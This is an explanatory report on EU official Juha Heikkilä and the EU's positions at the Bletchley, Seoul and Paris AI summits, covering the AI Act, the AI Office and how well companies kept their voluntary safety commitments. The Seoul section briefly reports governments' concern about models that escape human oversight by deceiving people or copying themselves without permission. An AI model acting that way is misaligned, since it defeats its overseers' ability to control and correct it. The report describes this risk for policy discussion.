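# Juha Heikkilä and the EU's positions at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

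## Who Juha Heikkilä is and why the EU takes part in AI summits

Juha Heikkilä is a European Commission official who works on the international side of artificial intelligence (AI). The Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), proposes EU laws, enforces some of them and, with the member states' permission, acts for the EU abroad. Since 2023 its work abroad has included a series of AI summits, where governments, companies and researchers discuss the most capable AI systems. The governments also endorse a joint summit statement, which is not legally binding. The EU has its own binding AI law, and Heikkilä has publicly explained why it still takes part in the summits.

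Heikkilä did research in computational linguistics at the University of Helsinki, took a doctorate in linguistics at Cambridge and joined the Commission in 1998. According to EU Agenda's *Mr Juha Heikkilä*, a speaker profile from his years as a manager, he rose from project officer to deputy head of the Commission's robotics and AI unit in 2008 and became its head in May 2014. The unit mainly funded research, with a budget of €70 million to €80 million a year, and planned to put up to €700 million over seven years into a partnership with the robotics field. It also played a large part in the Commission's 2018 AI strategy, according to *Juha Heikkilä*, a profile from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). He then became an adviser responsible for developing that strategy's international dimension.

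The latest dated evidence that he holds this post is from July 2025, when the British government's list of expert advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* gave his title as "Adviser for Artificial Intelligence, European AI Office" and named him as the EU's nominee. The Commission's page on the AI Office, updated since May 2026, still includes an adviser for international affairs but gives no name. The seat on the expert panel carries limited political weight because members comment on drafts of a scientific review. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) describes their contribution as technical feedback only, with no endorsement of any policy.

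### The three summits

| Summit | Date | Host | Main texts | EU endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | Yes |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent; Seoul Ministerial Statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Yes, for the government texts; only companies made the Commitments |
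| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Yes |

The signatories changed considerably from one summit to the next. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, counted 29 governments behind the first declaration, including the United States and China. The text in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists only eleven parties to the leaders' Statement of Intent in Seoul, including the EU. A wider group of 27 countries and the EU affirmed the ministers' statement there, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. In Paris, 58 countries signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, as The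 Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit* (2025).

### The AI Act and the AI Office

The AI Act is the EU's binding law on AI. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and Daily Sabah reported that member states gave it final approval in the week of the Seoul summit. It has been in force since August 2024. It takes a risk-based approach, with stricter requirements where the expected harm is greater and few or none where it is small. It bans a handful of uses. High-risk systems must pass checks before they go on sale, and national authorities monitor them afterwards. Heikkilä, citing the Commission's estimate, has said that 80 or perhaps 85 percent of systems face no new requirements. The rules apply to anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based.

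The AI Act's duties take effect in stages. Heikkilä explained the timetable on a panel in Geneva on 29 May 2024, transcribed in Digital Watch's *State of play of major global AI Governance processes* (2024). The bans would apply six months after the law came into force, the rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks and go into many products) after 12, and those for high-risk systems after 24 or 36. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Heikkilä also often stresses that the Act regulates uses of AI, not the technology itself. That is true of the bans and the high-risk rules, but less true of the rules for general-purpose models, whose providers have duties before anyone has settled on a particular use.

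The AI Office, a part of the Commission, is responsible for those models. It can evaluate a general-purpose model, demand information and corrective measures from the provider, and impose sanctions. It also coordinates the national authorities that enforce the rest of the Act, funds research and innovation, and handles international work, which includes Heikkilä's post. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff, in six units with two advisers. By June 2026 the office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*.

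### Who speaks for the EU

Politicians speak for the EU at the summits. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke at Bletchley in a session on safety priorities (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023). She brought two executive vice-presidents to Paris, Stéphane Séjourné and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for AI (*President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné attend*, 2025). Heikkilä is an official who ranks below the commissioners and below Lucilla Sioli, the director of his office (OpenForum Europe, *Lucilla Sioli*). He can explain a position but cannot commit the EU to one. He seems careful about the difference. When he told the Geneva panel that the EU wanted to work with other jurisdictions on guardrails for AI, he attributed the aim to the President's State of the Union speech.

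None of these people can sign a summit statement for the EU on their own authority. The Commission needs the consent of the member states, who meet in the Council of the European Union. Council file 5812/25, on the Paris text, shows how it gets that consent. The Council's secretariat describes the early steps in *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025). On 19 November 2024 the Commission informed the Council that it intended to take part and to endorse the resulting statements, which would be non-binding instruments. The institutions agreed on a standing procedure for such instruments in 2017. On 2 December the Council authorised the Commission to negotiate.

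Drafts then went to the Council's working party on telecommunications on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, and national delegations could send written comments. Austria did, according to the register entry in the Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People* (2025). The Commission revised the text in response and submitted a final version on 4 February.

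On 5 February the Council's secretariat asked every member state whether it authorised the Commission to endorse the text on behalf of the Union. The deadline was noon the next day, according to the Council's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). After two extensions, all delegations had voted in favour by 7:09 pm on 6 February, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025). Italy attached a reservation that it would decide later whether to join a planned platform for public-interest AI, because there was too little detail about it. So a member state can agree to the EU's endorsement without signing up to each project in the text. The version sent to delegations on 7 February, the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still had "XX countries"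 in place of the number of participants.

The member states therefore had their real influence in January, because when they voted, four days before the summit opened, they could only accept or refuse a finished text. The Council used the same kind of procedure a year later for the New Delhi summit, and its note, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is labelled "2nd step". The EU endorsed that declaration too.

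### Two reasons for taking part

Heikkilä gave his fullest account of why the EU takes part in AI summits in June 2025, at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy. The forum's record of the session, *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025), is uncorrected live captioning, and the organisers warn that it may contain errors. His general meaning is clear enough, but the record may not be reliable for individual words. He named Seoul, Paris and the coming summit in India as meetings the EU was involved in. He did not name Bletchley, though the Commission President had spoken there, but it would be rash to read anything into an omission from a quick spoken list.

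There is no known published record of remarks by Heikkilä at Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. His views on the summits come from panels elsewhere, mostly in transcripts of similar quality. (In the one from Geneva in 2024, a Korean vice-minister appears to discuss the "Blitzkrieg Summit".)

Heikkilä's first reason for the EU to take part in AI summits was to promote its goals, which he summed up as a global level playing field for trustworthy, human-centric AI. The second was to keep the declarations from such events compatible with the EU's strategy and regulations, so that it does not end up with "international commitments which are somehow conflicting" with either.

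He did not define "compatible", but the worry about conflict implies a fairly exact test. A summit statement is incompatible only if the EU would have to break or drop one of its own rules to follow it. The statement may skip whole subjects that the AI Act covers, or call for voluntary steps where the Act imposes duties.

The Commission could not enforce the AI Act and also honour a summit promise to leave general-purpose AI models to voluntary commitments alone, or to accept other countries' safety tests in place of the EU's own checks on high-risk systems. These examples are hypothetical, and summit texts are seldom so definite. The Paris text, for instance, refers to open AI models "in compliance with countries frameworks", which leaves every government's law unchanged. The EU endorsed the main government texts at all three summits, so if compatibility with EU law ever affected a text,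 it did so during drafting.

A conflict between a non-binding text and a regulation would probably hurt the EU politically, even though the text cannot override the regulation. A company under investigation by the AI Office, or its home government, could point to the EU's endorsement of the text and ask why Brussels was now doing the opposite.

The strategy part of the test is looser than the legal part. Anyone can compare a draft with the AI Act, but the Commission sets its own strategy and can change it, so it could object to a great deal on strategic grounds. For example, an international pause on training larger models would not obviously breach the Act, but it would fit poorly with the AI Continent action plan of April 2025, in which the Commission set out to build up Europe's AI industry.

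On Heikkilä's account, the EU is mostly defending its own rules rather than seeking new ones. The second reason is defensive on its face, and the first is nearly so, because he wants a level playing field on which others move towards the EU's approach. He told the forum that the risk-based approach, the foundation of the AI Act, also appears in the G7's principles for AI developers and in some summit statements, and he counted this as common ground. He asked for no new international rule, though he did ask for a new body, calling the independent scientific panel that the United Nations was then setting up "quite a crucial component" of its plans. At Bletchley the AI Act was still a proposal under negotiation, so the EU had less to defend there than in Paris.

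### Too many forums

Heikkilä also told the June forum that the multiplication of international bodies and meetings on AI was "not necessarily sustainable in the long run". The EU takes part in the G7, the G20, the OECD's working groups, the network of AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced models) and the summits, and it follows the United Nations talks through its member states. He praised the merger of one such body, the Global Partnership on AI, into the OECD's work, because the two had overlapping groups of experts, and he wanted the new United Nations dialogue on AI to avoid duplicating what already existed. Melinda Claybaugh of Meta, a company the EU regulates, had made much the same complaint a few minutes earlier.

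At a panel in Geneva on 10 July 2025, the moderator asked each panellist for one step they wanted within twelve months. Heikkilä chose streamlining, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025). He said that more initiatives had meant more monitoring and reporting, which burdened developers, but he doubted that twelve months would be enough. Earlier in the session he had called for more follow-up on whether governance measures work, which also requires reporting. The two requests are compatible only if there are fewer schemes and each is properly checked.

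A few months earlier, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) had argued in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* for building up one of these forums, the AI summits. In their view, the summits had become a distinct venue that had produced the Bletchley Declaration, the companies' safety commitments from Seoul and the international scientific report on AI safety. They attributed this to the format, the regular schedule and the ability to get concrete commitments from governments and industry. They wanted the series to be less improvised and more formally structured, and examined how it should choose hosts, run a secretariat, select participants, set agendas and decide how often to meet. They acknowledged that the summit landscape was crowded.

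The disagreement is about whether the summits do something that no other forum does. The case for them is weaker than it looks on company commitments, because the G7 had its own code of conduct for developers, and twenty companies had published reports under it by April 2025. But the G7 does not include China, which signed at Bletchley and in Paris. The scientific report also grew out of Bletchley, and the EU thought it worth nominating Heikkilä to the panel that advises on it. However, Velasco and colleagues published a week before the Paris summit, where the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The UK had hosted the first summit, so its refusal makes it harder to present the summits as the natural home for AI diplomacy.

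Heikkilä never proposed dropping the summits. His most concrete objection was to the reporting, and the two positions can be reconciled on that point if a developer writes one account of its safety practices and submits it under every voluntary scheme it has joined, whichever forum set it up.

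## Bletchley 2023: agreement on risks, not on rules

The Bletchley Declaration was easy for the EU to endorse. It described the dangers of advanced AI at some length and left the rules to each country. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, and New Zealand joined a year later. Only six EU member states were listed individually, so the other 21 took part only through the EU.

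The member states seem to have had less formal control over the Bletchley text than over the later Paris one. A Council document of 25 October 2023 already contained the final version, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023). The Council of the European Union recorded that every delegation voted in favour in a written vote held from 27 to 30 October. The vote approved both the negotiations and the endorsement, so the member states authorised the negotiations after they had ended.

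### What the governments agreed

The Declaration opens with AI already used in housing, jobs, schools, health care and the courts. The signatories named bias, privacy, human oversight and deceptive content as issues there, but did little more about them than welcome other forums' work.

Most of the rest of the Bletchley Declaration concerns frontier AI, which the signatories defined as general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available, plus any narrower system with similarly dangerous abilities. They worried that people would deliberately misuse these models, or that the models would not do what people intended. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

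The signatories were much vaguer about what they wanted from developers. They said companies at the frontier have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. They also encouraged these companies to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. The signatories set no deadline or minimum standard, and did not say what should happen to a model that fails a test.

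The Declaration let each country choose its own rules. The signatories agreed to build "respective risk-based policies", accepted that these might differ with national circumstances and law, and said that a country could classify AI by risk if it wished. The AI Act classifies AI this way, so the Declaration meets Heikkilä's later test of compatibility with EU law.

A smaller group went a little further on 2 November. Ten countries, the EU and several AI companies discussed testing new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models developed on their territory. They also preserved the responsibilities of governments in places where those models are deployed. This matters a good deal to the EU because Mistral AI was the only company in the group based there.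 If only the home country's tests counted, the EU would depend on other governments to check nearly every frontier model that Europeans use.

Several participants at Bletchley suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Another suggestion was that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. The summary does not say who made these suggestions, and the participants left them for later summits.

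Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported that more than 100 civil society organisations called the summit a missed opportunity, dominated by big technology companies and closed to the people AI was most likely to affect, such as workers.

### Von der Leyen's four pillars

Von der Leyen asked for more than the Declaration contained. Her speech of 2 November is the EU's stated position at Bletchley, and the words are hers, not Heikkilä's. In the prepared text, von der Leyen proposed a safety system with four elements:

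- an independent scientific community with the public money and supercomputer time to evaluate AI systems
- internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing AI safety
- a standard practice of reporting and following up every significant incident, as in aviation
- an international system of alerts fed by "trusted flaggers".

Half of this system deals with problems that have already occurred. She reasoned that nobody can test a complex algorithm exhaustively, so developers must act quickly when problems appear, including after a model is on the market.

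She also said that companies' responsibility should grow with the capability and risks of their models. But she wanted public authorities to have binding rules and powers to intervene, as a "complement and backstop to self regulation".

She gave the AI Act, then in the last stages of negotiation, as her example of such rules. She presented it as a restrained law that would support innovation and regulate only the high risks. She said the AI Office, then still an idea under discussion, could oversee the most advanced models, act on alerts and enforce common rules in all 27 member states. She also said it should cooperate with the new British and American safety institutes.

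These two descriptions are not quite consistent, because a law that regulates only high-risk uses applies according to what people do with AI, whereas an office for the most advanced models covers them according to how powerful they are, regardless of use.

### Two meanings of "risk-based"

Almost any government can agree to a risk-based approach, because governments can support stricter rules for greater harm without agreeing on how to judge the harm.

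The AI Act mostly judges risk by how AI is used. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes four tiers: prohibited practices, high risk, limited risk (where transparency is the main concern) and minimal risk. High-risk areas include employment, law enforcement and the courts. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), EU lawmakers and the Commission sorted these risks in advance and in the abstract, and companies must work out part of the concrete risk themselves. At Bletchley, governments were mainly concerned with what the strongest models could do if people misused them or lost control of them.

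Suppose a company trains a very large chatbot model, and a recruitment firm later builds it into software that ranks job applicants. Under the Bletchley agenda, governments would examine the model itself to find out whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They would care much less about how the recruitment firm used it, although they did mention employment among the everyday uses that carry risks.

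Under the AI Act, the ranking software is high-risk because it helps decide who gets a job. Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, its provider will have to put it through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements), provide for human oversight and keep technical documentation. Software that used the same model to write lunch menus would face almost no requirements.

A small, cheap program that ranked applicants would be just as high-risk under the EU AI Act as one that used a large model, but nobody at Bletchley would have called the smaller program frontier AI.

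The Act also imposes obligations for the large model itself, whether it is used to rank applicants or write menus. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that the law distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model plus further parts such as a user interface. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), the rules for general-purpose models cover the model, the high-risk rules cover the system, and both can apply at once. So the chatbot developer and the recruitment firm could each have obligations for the same product.

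### Does the AI Act regulate only uses?

At the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, Heikkilä repeated his usual point that the AI Act covers uses and not the technology. He was right about the ranking software, but the Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models sets a threshold that has nothing to do with use.

A general-purpose model falls into the strictest class if it has "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind such risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A machine doing a billion billion of these every second would need nearly four months to reach the threshold. The threshold measures only the technology, so anyone can apply it without knowing what the model is for. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same class if its capabilities or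 impact are equivalent.

In Heikkilä's defence, the Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the EU is not regulating the science. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) also argues that high-impact capabilities are not enough by themselves, because the model must pose a systemic risk as the Act separately defines it. But the Act defines that risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models (quoted in the glossary of Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so this second requirement still depends on capability.

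The history of the law probably explains the mismatch. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and the Council and the European Parliament later proposed adding them. Heikkilä's description fits that draft better than the law the EU adopted. He knew about the added rules, since he had given the date for them in Geneva a year earlier, so his remark seems to have been shorthand for an audience that thought the EU regulated everything.

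Heikkilä's estimate that 80 or maybe 85 percent of AI systems would be unaffected counts systems, while the general-purpose rules apply to models. One regulated model could be used in thousands of systems that face no requirements of their own without changing the estimate. The estimate also doesn't measure how many people use the remaining 15 or 20 percent, or how much harm those systems could do. Heikkilä did not explain how the Commission had arrived at it. "Unaffected" was also slightly too strong at the time, because the Act's duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI had applied since February 2025, whatever the risk tier.

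### The same phrase in three texts

Heikkilä's other claim from that session is better supported. He said the risk-based approach was one of the few constants in international AI discussions and that "some of the statements" from summits reflected it. Readers can easily check the wording in the Declaration, in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) and in the Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories.

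| Text | Risk-based wording | What the passage is about |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "risk-based policies" | Each country's own policies on frontier AI |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | "risk-based approach" and "risk-based approaches" | Making national frameworks work together; policy and governance in general |
| Paris statement, 2025 | None | The only risks it names are those to information integrity |

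"Some" was therefore the right word. But Heikkilä was speaking four months after Paris, and only the newest of the three texts lacked the phrase, which fits poorly with his view that all these efforts "go in the same direction".

Even where the phrase does appear, it reflects limited agreement. Governments have converged on the principle that obligations should be proportionate to potential harm, according to *Bounding the Black Box*, but they enforce it very differently, and no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. A country with only voluntary guidance could correctly call its policy risk-based. The phrase is evidence that other governments accept proportionality, but weak evidence that they accept the EU's way of sorting uses, or its penalties.

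### The International AI Safety Report

Bletchley's most lasting result was probably the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the state of the science. The governments agreed to support it, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit (UK government, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). A second edition followed in February 2026.

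The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how people can reduce them. It contains no policy recommendations. The second edition focuses more narrowly than the first on risks that arise at the frontier of capability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the first edition, published in 2025, also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The change takes the report further from the AI Act's main concern, because bias, the obvious worry about software that ranks job applicants, is now outside the report's focus.

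Heikkilä has held the EU's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel since *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024), which listed him under DG Connect, the Commission's digital policy department. By January 2025 his affiliation was the AI Office. He kept the seat for the 2026 edition, where Bengio lists him among the 92 authors.

That credit does not mean he wrote any of it, and the writers choose which of the panel's comments to use. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* gives the Chair the final decision. The panel and the Chair agreed on those working procedures, and a member who disagrees with the text can ask for the report to record the dissent. The UK government also expects members to promote the findings at home. But Heikkilä cannot veto any of the text, and the report's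 conclusions do not bind him or the Commission.

The AI Act's own scientific panel is easy to confuse with Bengio's, but it has a formal power that Bengio's lacks. Its 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. After such an alert, the Commission can classify a model as having systemic risk, which gives the model's provider extra legal duties.

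## Seoul 2024: voluntary commitments beside binding law

The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 produced four texts. The EU endorsed three of them alongside other governments. In the fourth, which no government signed, 16 companies promised to manage the dangers of their own models.

### What the governments endorsed

The leaders met by video on the first day, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, a broad text that treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not join this time, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

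The same eleven parties annexed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published in full. They said their publicly backed institutes might share information about models, monitor incidents and build tests together, and they wanted an international network for this work.

On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which goes into more detail about severe risks. They singled out models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen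 work on severe AI risks* (2024) described this plan as the first agreement between countries to develop shared thresholds, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

None of these texts names the EU's representative. The leaders' Declaration lists the European Union among the "world leaders", and the ministers' text mentions "the representative of the European Union". *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) lists the European Commission among the participants. Only five member states joined the ministers' statement individually, so the other 22 took part only through the EU.

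The government texts easily met Heikkilä's later test of compatibility with EU law. In the version the Australian government published, the leaders ask for governance frameworks that can work together rather than identical ones. They support AI safety institutes and also "supervisory bodies", a term that could include a regulator like the AI Office. They only "note" the companies' commitments, so the EU had not accepted these as a substitute for the AI Act.

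### What the companies promised

The sixteen companies included most of the leading American developers, two from South Korea, two from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Mistral AI was the only one based in the EU. The full text of their Frontier AI Safety Commitments is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Each company promised to:

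1. assess the risks of a frontier model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close its models come to them
3. explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft
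4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard can bring the risk back down
5. publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit in February 2025.

OpenAI's framework is one example, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced models. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI then holds back the release until it judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

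The companies also agreed to give trusted actors, including their "home governments", details that were too sensitive to publish. A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered, so this did little for the EU, since fifteen of the sixteen companies were headquartered outside it.

Bengio welcomed the commitments in the British announcement but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

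### The AI Act's duties and the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires similar risk management from any provider that puts a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk on the EU market, whether or not the company made a commitment in Seoul. The provider must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model. It must test the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and keep the model secure.

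These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, as the European Commission explains on its service desk for the Act. The postponement of the high-risk rules did not directly affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The Act leaves much of the detail to the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. On a panel in Geneva on 10 July 2025, Heikkilä said that independent chairs had led the drafting and more than 1,000 stakeholders had taken part. He stressed that the code was flexible because signatories can in some cases choose how to reduce a risk. He also said that signing it would bring a "presumption of compliance", which slightly overstates the legal effect. The Act lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but reserves the formal presumption for harmonised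 European standards.

Much of the Code resembles the Seoul commitments. The companies in Seoul promised to set risk thresholds, and signatories to the Code are expected to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The companies also promised to assign roles, responsibilities and resources. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must allocate four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

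| | Seoul company commitments | AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Every provider of such a model on the EU market | Providers that choose to sign |
| What they owe | Risk assessments, thresholds, safeguards and a public framework | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | A framework for the AI Office, with measurable risk tiers and clear responsibilities |
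| Who checks | No official body; outside groups read what companies publish | The AI Office | The AI Office |
| What follows a breach | Bad publicity | Orders to correct the problem or withdraw the model, and fines | No separate fine, but the provider must show compliance with the Act another way |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

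### The AI Office among the safety institutes

The AI Office is part of the body that enforces the law on the models it evaluates, while the safety institutes usually depend on a developer's cooperation.

Heikkilä made a related point a week after the Seoul summit, at the AI Governance Day held in Geneva in May 2024 by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ITU's *AI Governance Day* paraphrases him as saying that the AI Office's scope is much broader than the safety institutes', because it also covers research, innovation, deployment and international engagement. The paraphrase does not mention legal powers, which now seem the more important difference, but the AI Act was not yet in force and the AI Office had no such powers to use.

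A broad scope has a drawback as well as advantages. The same office both promotes and polices European AI, a conflict that an institute that only tests models doesn't have.

The network the leaders had called for in Seoul held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its mission statement, in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes the members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", a term that fits the AI Office. The ten members included the European Commission. Kenya joined without having endorsed the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy had endorsed it but took part only through the EU.

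The AI Office and the UK coordinated a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). Under the statement, assessments should be transparent, comprehensive and reproducible, involve a range of stakeholders and produce findings people can act on, and developers should repeat them over time. The members also discussed synthetic content and a prototype of a joint testing exercise.

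In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The name no longer includes the word "safety", but the work is still mostly about testing. The network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance for independent evaluators, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, bring out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. Next, the members plan to work on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

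None of this binds companies, but it could help the AI Office. A provider facing a fine would probably find it harder to dispute a test if other governments' institutes had agreed on the method.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

At the Geneva panel on 10 July 2025, Heikkilä called for fewer overlapping schemes and more follow-up. According to the Digital Watch transcript, he said that trust depends on knowing whether and how far measures "were put into practice and how effective they are". He said that legislation has a built-in mechanism for this and that softer approaches need one too.

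He did not apply this to the Seoul commitments, but they are a good test of it because the companies had promised a specific document by a specific date. By the deadline, six of the sixteen companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to a civil society tracker cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

There was little improvement over the next ten months. Four more companies had joined, making twenty signatories. By December 2025, METR counted twelve with a published framework, including ten of the original sixteen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with nothing comparable, among them Mistral. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. All three Chinese signatories were among the companies without a framework, as *Frontier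 Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found. This makes Zhipu's signature somewhat weaker evidence of the commitments' global reach, which the British government had presented it as showing.

Not every published framework contains what the company promised. METR checked the twelve frameworks for common elements and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

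Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

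These scores are harsh, partly because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Their more damaging finding, which does not depend on that comparison, is that the frameworks are often too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. Many thresholds rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, although the companies had agreed in Seoul that it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold.

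A little over half of the Seoul companies published something, and half of those included the main promises, which roughly answers the first half of Heikkilä's question. The second half, whether the measures work, is almost entirely unanswered. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and they warn that a company may do more or less than it writes down.

Governments did not follow up much either. They had promised proposals for shared thresholds before Paris, and the EU had joined that promise.

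### The argument for experiment

Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up to work on safety. Speaking before Heikkilä on the July 2025 panel, he gave the best reason for patience with voluntary frameworks. He said some dangers could appear so quickly and on such a scale that people would notice the harm too late to act. Ordinary risk management is poorly suited to such dangers, he argued, so companies need a new instrument. He described the frameworks as being in an "emerging experimentation phase" and hoped institutions would adopt the results over time.

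This argument has some merit, because nobody in 2024 knew the right way to set a threshold for help with biological weapons, and a detailed law might have locked in a bad method. The EU also benefited from the experiments, since Heikkilä told the same panel that the Code was meant to take account of current industry practice.

But an experiment needs published results, and the signatories that published nothing have contributed little to this one. Frequent revision is also hard to interpret, because a company may revise its framework either because it is learning or because it finds its promises inconvenient. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has revised its framework eight times since September 2023, including five since February 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. The Seoul commitments had allowed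 changes only if companies explained them publicly.

Meserole mostly agreed with Heikkilä about follow-up. Later in the session he picked up Heikkilä's point about trust and asked for a global norm that frontier developers publish a risk management framework and regular updates on how they are carrying it out. He also wanted formal standards much sooner than the four or five years he thought an existing one had taken. They differed mainly on who should do the checking. Meserole wanted the public to judge from what companies publish, while the EU has given the job to a regulator.

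### Does the AI Act pass the same test?

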